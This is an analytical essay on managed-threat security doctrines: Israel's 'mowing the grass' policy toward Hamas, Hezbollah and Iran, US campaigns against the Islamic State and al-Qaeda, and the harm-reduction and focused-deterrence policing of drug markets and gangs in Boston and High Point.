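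The part about Iron Dome holds up better. T. X. Hammes, who had warned in 2014 that mowing was becoming outdated, describes a cycle of adaptation in *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (Hammes 2023). Hamas dug tunnels when Israel strengthened its surface defences, and fired more rockets when Israel attacked the tunnels. After Iron Dome countered the rockets, Hamas spent years preparing an attack that would defeat both Iron Dome and the new barrier. Missile defence therefore let the government put off deciding what to do about Hamas while Hamas prepared the attack.

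### Paying for quiet

Alternatively, the doctrine may have failed because Israel had stopped following it. Inbar and Shamir's version targeted Hamas's capacity and treated its motivation as fixed. By 2023 Israel was doing nearly the opposite. The army's investigators describe a "conflict management" policy that tried to reduce Hamas's motivation for war, mainly by improving living conditions in Gaza. Israel let Qatar send in suitcases of cash and let Gazans cross the border to work.

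Aharon Haliva, then head of military intelligence, said publicly in December 2022 that he expected the quiet after May 2021 to last five years, partly because Hamas valued economic stability and jobs in Israel. Jones and Pinfold quote him adding that he stood behind the prediction "not with a grain of salt", although his role was to doubt. The 7 October attack ended the quiet after less than half of those five years.

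There was certainly some drift. But the attack came about two years and five months after the 2021 operation, and two of the three earlier gaps between large operations had been longer, so Israel was not late in launching another by its own standards. It is also unclear whether stricter mowing would have helped, since the 2021 operation left the plan intact. A raid on training sites in 2022 might have disrupted the plan, but only if somebody had recognised that the training was preparation for the attack.

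The drift also followed fairly naturally from the doctrine. If a government judges its policy by how long the quiet lasts, cash and work permits appear to achieve the same result as bombing, with much less money and bloodshed. But unlike bombing, they don't reduce the other side's capacity, and a government that measures only quiet can't see that difference.

### Assumptions from the Prime Minister's Office

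Jones and Pinfold blame the failure mainly on political leaders' assumptions and treat the missed signals as its immediate trigger. In their account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu considered peace with the Palestinians impossible and undesirable. A contained Hamas in Gaza and a weak Palestinian Authority in the West Bank meant that Israel had nobody to negotiate with. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and an opponent of Netanyahu, said in 2019 that Netanyahu's strategy was "to keep Hamas alive and kicking". Netanyahu denies having such a strategy.

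They suggest that the intelligence cycle reinforced the assumption that Hamas was contained. The Prime Minister's Office oversees the intelligence services and sets their requirements, so if it asks how to manage a contained Hamas, analysts start from the premise that Hamas is contained. Officers lower down then censored reports that contradicted the premise. Israel also has no equivalent of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings the agencies together to reach a collective view and might have challenged the assumption. Israelis call such a ruling assumption a *conceptzia*, a term from the inquiry into the surprise attack of October 1973, before which analysts had been sure that Egypt wouldn't be ready for war for years.

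Deference explains why so many people in separate organisations made the same error, which individual incompetence does not. But the evidence for it is mixed. Jones and Pinfold acknowledge that no evidence has emerged that anyone told the political leadership about Jericho Wall. Some senior officers seem to have sincerely believed that Hamas was contained. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff on 7 October, had said in 2019 that Hamas was moving towards "an arrangement and calm". Some officials were also willing to contradict Netanyahu. In 2023 the head of the Shin Bet, the internal security service, and the head of research in military intelligence both warned him that war was becoming more likely, although Netanyahu's defenders point out that the Shin Bet's warning did not mention Gaza. Shared belief could account for much of what Jones and Pinfold attribute to deference.

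An inquiry with access to the prime minister's papers could help settle this, but Israel hasn't held one, although the military investigated itself. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) recounts that Netanyahu has repeatedly called for an investigation without establishing one, and that he wanted politicians to appoint its members. On 25 November 2026, a newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill for an independent state commission. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that the bill needs three more readings and that the commission would have a year to publish interim findings. The commission would examine Netanyahu's role in the period before the attack, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026).

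On the present evidence, the doctrine looks unsound because under it Israel left Hamas with the capacity for a mass attack, took quiet as proof that Hamas wouldn't use it, and kept too few soldiers on the border in case that was wrong. Better intelligence work could have prevented this disaster without removing the weakness. The payments and the political assumptions made the weakness worse, mainly by giving people reasons not to look for it.

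### The aim of destroying Hamas

After the attack, Israel's declared aim changed from weakening Hamas to destroying it. The army concluded that Israel must never again let a threat develop on its border. In October 2025, after two years of war, the United States brokered a ceasefire under which Hamas is supposed to disarm in phases while Israel withdraws from Gaza.

Fourteen months later, neither side had completed its part. In August 2026 Israel told the White House that it had "serious security concerns" about the proposed disarmament deal, according to ABC15's *Israel says it has serious concerns with Hamas disarmament deal* (2026). AlTaher's *Israel says it killed alleged Hamas members despite Gaza ‘ceasefire’* (2026) reports that in late November the Board of Peace, the US-created body overseeing the ceasefire, accused the Israeli military of obstructing the peace plan.

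Israel strikes Gaza almost daily and says it is hitting militants who are trying to rebuild Hamas's capabilities and plan attacks. On 6 December 2026, Israel killed Nafiz Sobaih, the fifth commander of Hamas's military wing to die since the war began. Sobaih had held the post for about six months, and his predecessor for only days. The strike killed six people, including two children, according to hospital figures in Geo News' *Israeli military claims it killed chief of Hamas's armed wing in Gaza* (2026).

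The Health Ministry counts more than 1,700 deaths in Gaza since the ceasefire, or about four a day. Seven Israeli soldiers and one contractor died in the same period. Figures that Berman and his colleagues compiled for 2007 to 2017 imply around 100 Gazan deaths a year outside the large operations, so the ceasefire has been more than ten times as deadly as the earlier intervals between wars.

Netanyahu still describes his policy as an offensive one to destroy Hamas. Gadi Eisenkot, the former general who was close to replacing him in early December, has promised to keep trying to destroy its capabilities, a more modest goal. Under either leader, frequent strikes on whatever Hamas rebuilds amount to degradation, but not quite to a managed-threat doctrine, because neither man openly accepts that some level of Hamas is tolerable. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell whether the strikes are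 succeeding or when they could stop.

Two features separate the present policy from the old one. Israel used to wait until rocket fire became too heavy before striking, but now it strikes at signs of rebuilding. Under the cutting-and-regrowth model, strikes this frequent could eventually eliminate Hamas if they keep finding targets. The ceasefire plan also has an end point, which mowing lacked. A committee of Palestinian technocrats is to take over daily government from Hamas, and an international force is to enter Gaza. Israel's cabinet approved the force in late November and insisted that its sole mission would be to disarm Hamas. The force's American commander hoped to have up to 500 troops there within two months, which seems very few for disarming a group that has survived more than two years of war.

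### Lebanon, Iran and the argument over scale

Israel's campaign against Hezbollah in September 2024 did far more damage than an ordinary round of mowing. Israel blew up thousands of the group's pagers and walkie-talkies, then killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and other senior figures. Jones and Pinfold, writing a few months later, judged Hezbollah crippled but far from defeated. Even so, less than two years later, in June 2026, Israel was again using air strikes and limited ground incursions in Lebanon, and Hezbollah was answering with drones and direct attacks on Israeli positions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Drones vs. Airstrikes* (2026).

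The analogy with grass fits Iran least well. Israel and the United States have attacked the country several times since 2024, and during the 2026 war President Trump suggested that American forces could return for "spot hits". Mona Yacoubian argues in CSIS's *Why “Mowing the Grass” Won’t Work in Iran* that such strikes would turn into permanent low-level war. Iran has more than 90 million people, 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and enough drones and missiles to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Repeated strikes would also give its leaders a stronger reason to build a nuclear weapon. Inbar and Shamir themselves had written that Iran "requires separate treatment".

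Yacoubian's case is persuasive because a defender has to be able to absorb the worst attack it leaves possible, and Israel barely met that condition with Hamas. The condition is much harder to meet with Iran, which can shut a major oil route and may one day have a nuclear weapon. A supporter of periodic strikes could reply that leaving Iran alone is also dangerous, and that strikes at least delay its weapons programmes. That is a reasonable case for an occasional strike in an emergency, but a delay is useful only if the defender uses the time, and mowing the grass includes no plan for doing so.

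Israeli critics of the policy draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Ezra Taylor, in The Jerusalem Post's *How Israel's 'mowing the grass' strategy brought us here*, calls the Iran war "another lawn to mow". Taylor recalls writing nearly identical reports of rocket fire from Gaza every week in 2019, and argues that this predictability was what the policy intended. Taylor also argues that Israel neglected diplomacy for so long that it had no coalition to help finish what its air force started. Ayoub (2026), in *The Washington deadline*, agrees that conflict management has collapsed but wants Israel to take permanent operational control and dismantle hostile forces before American politics turns against it.

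Ayoub's worry about timing is well founded. That same month, Netanyahu was already limiting strikes in Gaza because Washington wanted calm there and in Lebanon while it dealt with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu limits Gaza strikes as Donald Trump pushes Israel toward restraint*. Permanent control would require American patience for much longer than occasional strikes would, and Israel would have to keep soldiers indefinitely in territory it left in 2005.

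## The Islamic State and al-Qaeda after the loss of territory

American policy towards the Islamic State went from trying to destroy the group to managing it, the reverse of Israel's change in policy towards Hamas. The group grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, and in 2014 it seized large parts of Iraq and Syria and declared a caliphate. That September President Obama promised to "degrade, and ultimately destroy" it. American aircraft and special forces supported local troops, mainly the Iraqi army and the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), and in March 2019 the SDF took the group's last village.

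The Islamic State carried on as an underground network, and American forces stayed to hunt it. The official goal was still its "enduring defeat", but by mid-2026 American policy focused on "preventing ISIS's reorganization", according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026), a quarterly oversight report to Congress. No government can finish that task, because a group prevented from reorganising one year could still do so the next. This comes close to a managed-threat doctrine, although the United States never named a level of Islamic State activity it would tolerate.

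Al-Qaeda lost its sanctuary in Afghanistan in 2001, and in 2009 President Obama set the goal of disrupting, dismantling and defeating it. When American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, President Biden said that the United States could still strike terrorists there from outside the country. In July 2022 a drone strike killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul. In *The Fate of Global Jihadism Today* (2026), Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute argues that American officials again treat the jihadist movement as a "manageable nuisance", as they did in the 1990s.

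### From intelligence to strike to replacement

American special forces call their method find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse. Analysts find a target through intercepted calls, informants or captured documents. They then fix the target by establishing where the person will be and when, often by watching from drones for days. The finish is a raid or a missile strike. In a raid, soldiers also seize phones and papers and take prisoners, and analysts use what they learn from these to find the next target.

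A drone strike puts fewer soldiers at risk than a ground raid but usually yields no phones or prisoners that could provide intelligence. An air campaign therefore depends on others for intelligence, and in Syria the SDF supplied much of it. This arrangement became harder to sustain in April 2026, when the United States handed over its last open base in the country. American officers now coordinate with the Syrian government from Jordan, and the Lead Inspector General reports that approval procedures and political sensitivities affect the pace of joint work.

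The Islamic State replaces its losses by promoting deputies, recruiting and freeing prisoners. Between December 2025 and February 2026, American forces hit more than 100 Islamic State targets and killed or captured 50 fighters, according to military figures cited by the EU Agency for Asylum. UN experts estimated that the group had about 3,000 fighters in Iraq and Syria, so it lost less than 2 percent of them. During the same months, a detention camp emptied, which gave the group a chance to recover far more people than it had lost.

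### The prisons and camps

After the caliphate fell, the Syrian Democratic Forces held about 10,000 men and teenage boys in prisons and about 60,000 people, mostly women and children, in camps. Courts never tried most of the foreigners, and many governments refused to take their citizens back. Detention took far more people out of the group's reach than later strikes did. It also concentrated them in a few places, where a single attack or political crisis could free thousands. In January 2022, more than 200 Islamic State fighters attacked a prison in the city of Hasakah, and the fighting lasted ten days.

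The system collapsed in early 2026, when Syria's new government, which had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, took over the north-east and the SDF's guards withdrew. The Islamic State had little to do with this. About 200 prisoners escaped from Shaddadi prison, though Syrian forces recaptured most of them. According to Zelin, the American military moved more than 5,700 detained men to Iraq in 23 days. The transfer probably prevented a much worse escape, but it moved the detention problem to Iraq without solving it.

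Al-Hol, the largest camp, closed in February. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026) cites the UN Secretary-General's finding that between 15,000 and 20,000 of its former residents were still unaccounted for in July. The UN believes more than 1,000 of them joined the Islamic State or other armed groups. Even if only a tenth of those joined the Islamic State, they would outnumber two to one the fighters American forces removed that winter. The fate of about 3,000 other prisoners was also unclear. The SDF still guards Roj, a smaller camp with about 2,400 people.

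Detained fighters are out of action only while someone guards the prison, so a defender who relies on detention has to count them as capacity that could return. The simple model of cutting and regrowth, by contrast, assumes that a strike permanently removes part of the adversary's capacity.

### Attacks and fighters in Iraq and Syria

The table shows attacks that the Islamic State claimed. The Hudson Institute compiled the Iraqi figures up to 2024. The Syrian figures for 2022 and 2023 come from BBC Monitoring, as cited in Atlas News' *ISIS Attacks Down Globally in 2023* (2023). The rest come from Zelin.

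| Year | Claimed in Iraq | Claimed in Syria |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,252 | – |
| 2020 | 1,459 | – |
| 2021 | 1,127 | – |
| 2022 | 484 | 292 |
| 2023 | 151 | 112 |
| 2024 | 66 (to mid-November) | 293 (year before Assad fell) |
| 2025 | 16 | 134 (year after Assad fell) |

Zelin counts 2,307 attacks that the Islamic State claimed in Iraq in 2019, nearly twice the Hudson Institute's figure, so the starting level is uncertain. Claimed attacks there have fallen by about 99 percent on either count. When Zelin wrote in 2026, the group had claimed only three attacks in Iraq that year and was on course for about 68 in Syria.

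The Islamic State's claims are a better guide to its attacks in Iraq than in Syria. *The Islamic State at Low Ebb in Iraq* counted an average of 330 attacks a quarter between July 2020 and November 2021, whether or not the group claimed them. That is about 1,320 a year, fairly close to the 1,127 claims in 2021. In Syria, the ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, counted almost 700 attacks in 2024, more than twice the number of claims. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) says the group hides much of what it does in Syria, and attributes at least 129 attacks there to it in the six months from June 2025. That is a rate of about 260 a year, so the decline since 2024 looks real even without relying on claims.

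The Islamic State's attacks have fallen by a larger proportion than its membership. In August 2023, UN experts estimated that the group had 5,000 to 7,000 members in Syria and Iraq, according to Arab News' *Daesh group still has thousands in Syria and Iraq* (2023). By July 2026, the UN estimate was up to 3,000 fighters in Syria and a few hundred in Iraq. The head of US Central Command testified in May 2026 that attacks had dropped by 70 percent since 2023. If these figures are roughly right, the group lost about half its members, and those who remain carry out fewer attacks each on average. They could be frightened, short of money or saving themselves for later, and Gaza before October 2023 is a good reason not to assume they are frightened.

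### Kerman and Moscow

The Islamic State calls its affiliates provinces. The Taliban heavily attacked its Khorasan province (ISKP), which is based in Afghanistan, after the American withdrawal. BBC Monitoring counted 145 attacks claimed by ISKP in Afghanistan in 2022 and 20 in 2023. Containment looked successful at the end of 2023 if judged by those figures.

On 3 January 2024, suicide bombers killed 94 people at a memorial ceremony in Kerman, Iran. On 22 March, gunmen killed more than 140 at the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow. Zelin attributes both attacks to ISKP. The Washington Institute's *Tracking the Islamic State* (2026) reports an average of 4.6 casualties per claimed attack in the past year, based on Zelin's map of Islamic State activity. At that average, the deaths in Kerman and Moscow equal the casualties of about fifty attacks.

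Containment failed to prevent the attacks in Iran and Russia, but the intelligence was better than that result suggests. American officials said they had privately warned Iran, and the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned of an attack on concerts two weeks before the one in Russia. Monitoring a group from a distance can produce a warning, but the threatened country has to act on it, and Iran and Russia had little trust in Washington.

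The attacks also exposed a weakness of relying on the Taliban. The Taliban fight ISKP because it threatens their rule, so they have a strong reason to stop bombings in Kabul and a much weaker one to stop plots against Moscow or Berlin. The same seems to be true of attacks in neighbouring Pakistan, which rose in the first half of 2026 while ISKP's attacks in Afghanistan declined, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. Police pressure abroad has been more useful. In June 2026 Europol, eight European agencies and the FBI carried out a week-long operation against ISKP's support networks. But the UN still believes ISKP is rebuilding its ability to carry out infrequent attacks with many deaths, which yearly counts are worst at predicting.

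### Whether killing leaders works

Leadership targeting means killing or arresting a group's leaders to weaken it. Researchers have disagreed about it for years, partly because they compared different things.

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases of leadership removal between 1945 and 2004 and counted a removal as successful only if the group was inactive for the next two years. Most groups survived, especially old, large and religious ones. Groups that had lost leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that had not. That comparison is hard to interpret, because governments hunted hardest for the leaders of the strongest groups, which would probably have lasted longer anyway.

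Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work* (2012), tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Whether a leader survives can depend on chance, such as a bomb missing or his leaving the house ten minutes early, so the two sets of groups should otherwise be fairly similar. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the study covered 118 attempts in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns from 1975 to 2003, of which 46 removed the leader. Campaigns were more likely to end quickly, governments were more likely to win, and insurgent attacks were more likely to fall after successful attempts than after failed ones.

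This comparison is much better, but it does not quite match the choice governments face. A government can choose whether to try to kill a leader, but not whether the attempt succeeds, and 61 percent of the attempts in Johnston's data failed. If failed strikes kill bystanders and provoke revenge, trying could be worse than doing nothing even if success is better than failure.

The third study, Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and used survival analysis, which estimates how likely a group is to end in each year of its life. Groups that lost a leader were significantly more likely to end. Price's explanation is that leaders are hard to replace in organisations that are violent, secret and held together by shared values. The effect was strongest in a group's first years, shrank as the group aged and had nearly disappeared after twenty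 years.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. If a group loses its leader and collapses five years later, Jordan counts the leader's removal as a failure, while Price counts the collapse toward the effect of removing leaders. Johnston measures whether governments win wars against insurgents, which they can do even if remnants of the group survive. Jordan and Price largely agree about old groups. Al-Qaeda dates from 1988 and the Islamic State's first predecessor from about 1999, so neither study gives much reason to expect that the death of another leader will end either group.

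Jordan later attributed groups' survival to bureaucracy and popular support, which let them carry on without any particular person. In *No Silver Bullets*, a scholars' roundtable on Jordan's 2019 book, Craig Whiteside cited al-Qaeda in Iraq as a case where removing leaders backfired. American and Iraqi forces killed its two top men in April 2010, and their successor, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, later founded the caliphate. Colin Clarke pointed out that affiliates can keep fighting whatever happens to the central leadership.

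Baghdadi's death during an American raid in October 2019 had little immediate effect. The inspector general found that the Islamic State's capabilities in Syria "remained the same", according to HSToday's *DoD OIG*. The group's claims in Iraq rose by 17 percent the next year.

The more recent Iraqi record looks different, perhaps because the losses extended well below the top leadership. By late 2025 the group had lost four of its nine provincial leaders in Iraq and five of its seven branch heads. The UN Security Council's experts reported that it could still find replacements but had increasing trouble filling senior posts. The three studies each examine the loss of top leaders, so none directly tests this kind of attrition. It may work better than killing a single leader because a group needs experienced deputies to replace a leader quickly.

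American and Nigerian forces killed Abu Bakr al-Mainuki, the Islamic State's deputy leader, in May 2026. The UN Monitoring Team described the group as at a "lower ebb" after losing two deputy leaders, according to *The UN Monitoring Team’s latest report* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank FDD. Al-Mainuki also ran the group's network of provinces, so his death may damage coordination between them. It will probably do less damage to the provinces themselves, which raise most of their money locally.

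### Where pressure continued and where it stopped

Iraq is the strongest case for keeping up the pressure, because pressure was eased there once and sustained the next time. When American troops left in December 2011, the Islamic State's predecessor had about 700 members, according to a later estimate by CIA director John Brennan. By September 2014, the CIA estimated that the group had 20,000 to 31,500 fighters in Iraq and Syria. Even by the lower figure, it had more than tripled each year on average. At that rate, a campaign that destroyed half the group at a time would have had to do so about every seven months to keep its size steady. After the group lost its Iraqi cities in 2017, Iraqi and American forces kept hunting it, and this time it dwindled.

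The American departure can explain only part of that growth. Syria's civil war also gave the group a sanctuary and foreign recruits, and the Iraqi government alienated many Sunnis. The comparison still shows that a low estimate of a group's size is little reassurance when a change in conditions can let the group triple in a year.

The sequence was different in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM expanded while French troops were still present. The French fought jihadists in Mali from 2013 to 2022, and JNIM, founded in 2017, grew much stronger after they left. In September 2025 it announced a blockade on fuel imports into Mali and destroyed more than 300 tankers, and in April 2026 it killed the defence minister in a nationwide offensive. UN experts also reported that it received a single ransom of around $50 million. The Islamic State's Sahel branch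 has an estimated 2,000 members. The French withdrawal probably helped both groups, but nine years of raids and air strikes had not stopped them, and the Russian forces that came afterwards haven't either.

Counterterrorism in Somalia has had both successes and failures. With foreign help, security forces in Puntland, in the north, attacked the local Islamic State branch and cut it to 200 or 300 fighters. Attacks claimed by the branch rose from 7 in the first year of the Washington Institute's map to 93 in the third, which the institute treats as a sign of the branch's growing prominence. The third year was also the year of the Puntland offensive, so many of the attacks were probably those of a group fighting to survive. Further south, al-Qaeda's affiliate al-Shabaab regained most of the territory it had lost in 2022 and 2023 and at one point encircled the capital.

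The latest evidence from Syria so far contradicts the idea that American troops have to stay. Islamic State attacks surged in 2024 while the troops were there. Central Command counted 153 in Iraq and Syria in the first half of that year, a pace that would more than double the 2023 total, according to the Washington Examiner's *ISIS attacks in Syria and Iraq rising dramatically* (2024). The number of attacks the group claimed then fell by more than half in the year after Assad's overthrow, and American intelligence found that attacks declined further after the last troops left in April 2026. However, that assessment came only a few months after the withdrawal, and the group is now moving from the desert into cities, where it is harder to find.

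These cases suggest that having a competent local force matters more than who carries out the drone strikes. Iraq, Puntland and the new Syrian government had such a force, while Mali did not. Foreign strikes and intelligence made local forces more effective, but there is little sign that foreign support could replace them.

### A cheap success or a danger that moved

Those who consider the policy a success point first to Iraq, where an insurgency that once held Mosul now barely exists. The Islamic State holds no cities in the Middle East, and no jihadist organisation has directed a mass-casualty attack inside the United States since 2001, although a man who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans in January 2025. Congress provided about $15.9 billion for the operation in Iraq and Syria over the three budget years to 2026, or a little over $5 billion a year,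 compared with around $140 billion for the occupation of Iraq in 2008 alone. The policy cost Americans little partly because others suffered most of the deaths. The SDF says it lost about 11,000 fighters against the Islamic State.

Critics point to Africa, where, by Zelin's count, 85 percent of the 1,218 attacks the Islamic State claimed worldwide in 2025 took place. The UN team estimates that about two thirds of both movements' fighters are on the continent. Zelin adds that al-Qaeda and its affiliates have roughly 25,000 potential fighters, compared with an estimated 500 operatives in 2001. That fifty-fold increase is less alarming than it looks, because the 25,000 include local insurgents fighting for territory in Mali or Somalia, while the 500 were people at the centre of an international terrorist network.

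Pressure in Iraq probably did not push most of the violence into Africa. If it had, African attacks should have risen as Iraqi ones fell, but in 2023 the attacks claimed by the Islamic State fell by 65 percent in Iraq and by 43 percent in West Africa. Nigeria's insurgency began before the caliphate existed, and Mali's has its own causes. Some displacement has occurred. In August 2025, Iraqi authorities broke up a network that was moving fighters and money to West Africa. But most of the African growth looks like a separate problem that American policy neglected, not a consequence of success in Iraq.

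The more serious objection is that the United States may not sustain even this modest effort. When war with Iran began in February 2026, the anti-Islamic State command turned to protecting its troops and countering Iranian-backed militias. In April Washington suspended training for Iraqi forces to pressure Baghdad over those militias. In July Secretary of War Pete Hegseth confirmed that the whole operation would end by 30 September. At home, by Zelin's account, the government has moved counterterrorism agents to immigration work and cut the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from different agencies. Local forces might manage without American help in Iraq and perhaps in Syria. The analysts and agents leaving counterterrorism work at home are harder to replace, and they are the people most likely to notice if the Islamic State starts tripling again.

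## Drug markets and street gangs: harm reduction and focused deterrence

Harm reduction policing aims to limit the damage a drug market does, whatever its size, whereas the United States tried to keep the Islamic State small. *Applying harm reduction principles to the policing of retail drug markets* (Stevens, 2013) argues that police can rarely eliminate a retail drug market but can push it into a less harmful form. New dealers replace the ones who go to prison, because selling drugs takes little skill and the customers keep coming. An open-air market, where strangers buy on the street, tends to do more harm per dose sold than a hidden one, because its dealers have territory to fight over and residents have to walk past it.

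This argument depends on some drug dealing being more violent than the rest. Stevens traces the belief that all dealing is equally violent to research done near the peak of violence in New York's crack market. Studies of some heroin and cannabis markets found much less violence, and many dealers avoid it by relying on trust and repeat customers. Police could therefore reduce violence without reducing sales, or reduce sales and cause more violence.

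### What officers do differently

A police force that judges itself by arrests or drug seizures will go after the dealers who are easiest to catch or hold the most stock. Under harm reduction, police prioritize a dealer who shoots at rivals over one who sells more drugs quietly from a flat, and an open-air market beside family homes over a hidden one.

Officers also try to keep users out of court. In a year-long experiment that began in July 2001, police in the London borough of Lambeth stopped arresting people for possessing small amounts of cannabis, to free time for burglary, robbery and harder drugs. According to Stevens, Lambeth then had fewer non-drug crimes than other boroughs, and its police solved more of them. But when police across England and Wales began issuing cannabis warnings in 2004, they issued so many that more people received some kind of penalty, even though fewer were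 using the drug.

Diversion can also mean treatment instead of prosecution. People who entered Seattle's diversion programme were 60 percent less likely to be rearrested within six months than similar people who did not. In *Drug Policing in the 21st Century*, Lehman (2024) supports such programmes but thinks the true effect is much smaller, because people who accept treatment probably differ from those who refuse it.

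The hardest change for police is to hold back from arrests that would set off violence. *The impact of drug-related law enforcement activity on serious violence and homicide* (Wadsworth, Pardal and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened after police arrested the leader of the 22 Boys, a Chicago drug gang. Gun violence in the gang's territory rose in the first month, as neighbouring gangs tried to move in, and fell in the second. The arrest of a Latin Kings leader in the same neighbourhood had no visible effect, so police can't easily predict which arrests will lead to violence.

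Wadsworth and colleagues, working for the UK Home Office, reviewed 33 studies from 2011 onwards and found that more linked drug enforcement to increased violence than to decreased violence. In an earlier review, 14 of 15 studies linked enforcement to increased violence. These counts are weak evidence that enforcement causes violence, since police often step up enforcement where violence is already rising. The newer review includes no British studies and little on street dealing, and 14 of its studies concern Mexico.

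Enforcement that concentrated on a particular area or group did better, with four of seven studies finding less violence. But those four studies cover only Rio de Janeiro and High Point, a North Carolina city that borrowed its method from Boston.

### Operation Ceasefire in Boston

In Boston, homicides of people aged 24 and under rose from 22 in 1987 to 73 in 1990, and averaged 44 a year over the next five years. Harvard researchers formed a working group with police, prosecutors, probation officers and outreach workers. They found that most of the killings came from feuds among a small number of gang members whom the authorities already knew well.

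Police had recently stopped the shooting around Wendover Street by enforcing every possible law against the local gang. They served old warrants, shut down drug sales, checked on probationers and took away unregistered cars. They kept telling members that the police were there because of the shooting and would ease the pressure when it stopped. Some members eventually walked into the unit's headquarters with paper bags full of guns.

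Operation Ceasefire made this routine in 1996. The method became known as focused deterrence, which means telling named offenders which acts will bring a concentrated response and offering help to those who stop. The working group first mapped the gangs and their feuds. It then called gang members to meetings at a courthouse and told them that violence was the forbidden act. Attendance could be a condition of probation. If one member shot somebody, the whole gang would face the kind of response used on Wendover Street. Outreach workers offered services and tried to settle disputes.

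The most unusual part of focused deterrence is that authorities respond to the whole group when one member shoots someone. This gives the other members a reason to restrain a friend who wants revenge, and gives him an excuse to back down. It also puts pressure on people who fired no shots, although only through laws and probation terms that already applied to them.

Officials deliberately offered no truce over drugs. A gang that stopped shooting still faced ordinary drug enforcement, and violence brought additional enforcement. Ceasefire therefore only partly fits the definition of a managed-threat doctrine. It left gangs in existence and concentrated on their worst conduct, but it never announced a tolerable number of shootings. Governments have tried a related idea, conditional repression, against much larger criminal organisations.

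### How a threat against a few can tip many

The working group thought it could run only three or four intensive operations at once, and Boston had more feuds than that. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of drug policy, explained how such a small capacity could be enough. When many people break a rule, each one's chance of punishment is low, which encourages them to keep breaking it. In Lehman's example of a drug market, five arrests a week mean a weekly risk of 50 percent for each of ten dealers, but only 2.5 percent for each of 200. Kleiman's solution was to concentrate on a few offenders until they complied, and then extend the threat to others.

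Suppose a city has 20 violent gangs, and police can mount three full responses a month. Suppose a gang stops shooting only if it expects at least a 50 percent chance of a response. If police spread their effort evenly, each gang faces a 15 percent chance and none stops.

Now suppose the police name four gangs and promise to deal with those first. Even if all four keep shooting, each faces a 75 percent chance of a response, so all four stop. With their three responses free again, the police can name four more gangs while keeping the first four under threat. After five rounds, all 20 gangs are quiet. The police have the same capacity as before but rarely need to use it.

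The quiet can break down if too many gangs start shooting at once. If six do so in the same month, each still faces a 50 percent chance of a response, but with a seventh the chance falls to 43 percent, which is too low to deter them, and the other gangs can join in safely. Police therefore need to notice and answer the first few violations quickly. The example also assumes that gang members weigh risks calmly, but a frightened teenager may worry more about a rival than about the police. Boston's planners intended to warn the rivals too, which partly addresses this problem.

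### The High Point drug markets

From around 2004, police in High Point applied the method to four open-air drug markets. They listed the dealers in each market and found surprisingly few, between 16 and 32. They built a criminal case against each dealer, arrested the violent ones immediately and suspended the cases against the rest.

Police then invited the non-violent dealers and their families to a meeting with community leaders and service providers. Officials showed the dealers the evidence, told them to stop dealing and offered help finding work. Anyone who started selling again would face the case already on file. This made the threat much more believable than a general warning, since the police had done most of the work needed to carry it out.

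Before the meeting for the city's West End, narcotics officers had bought drugs there from 11 people at 17 locations. Lehman reports that they tried 16 times afterwards and could not buy any. Violent crime fell by 75 percent in the first 100 days.

Over several years, violent crime fell less sharply, by about 14 percent according to an evaluation covering all four neighbourhoods. RAND researchers, using a different comparison, estimated a 34 percent fall in the year after an intervention. Another study examined each neighbourhood separately and found significant reductions in two and no change in the other two. High Point probably did become safer, but these findings don't justify expecting a lasting fall of 75 percent elsewhere.

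### What the evaluations found

The original evaluation of Ceasefire associated it with a 63 percent fall in youth homicides and a 25 percent fall in gun assaults. Boston's decline was larger and more abrupt than in most other American cities. A National Research Council committee found the association compelling, but thought that too many things affect youth homicide to say how much of the decline Ceasefire caused. Gang violence later grew again, and Boston revived the programme in the mid-2000s. This time researchers compared gangs that police had targeted with similar untargeted gangs, and found a 31 percent reduction in shootings, which is a large effect but half the size of the 63 percent fall first reported for youth homicides.

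*Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations, none of them randomised. Nineteen found a notable reduction in crime. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

| Evaluations | Number | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs and violent groups | 12 | 0.66 |
| High-risk individuals | 3 | 0.20 |
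| Drug markets | 9 | 0.09 |
| Without a matched comparison | 12 | 0.70 |
| With a matched comparison | 12 | 0.19 |

Three quarters of the gang evaluations had no matched comparison, so weak methods could explain part of their larger effects. But the three gang studies with matched comparisons found effects between 0.41 and 0.57, while none of the six matched studies of drug markets found an effect above 0.25. Focused deterrence seems to work better against shooting than against dealing. One likely reason is that gangs can stop shooting without losing their income, while dealers can't stop dealing without losing theirs. In *Key findings* (2022), the UK's College of Policing rated the evidence for focused deterrence as strong and called the strategy effective in drug markets too, which seems too generous.

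Several attempts to copy High Point failed. Lehman reports that in one study of seven sites, only four held any meetings with dealers and only one reduced crime. In Peoria, Illinois, crime did not change significantly, and two thirds of surveyed residents who knew about the programme thought it had made no difference. Braga and colleagues attribute many of the poor results to a lack of community involvement. This is plausible, but if cities regularly can't carry out a method, the method is partly at fault.

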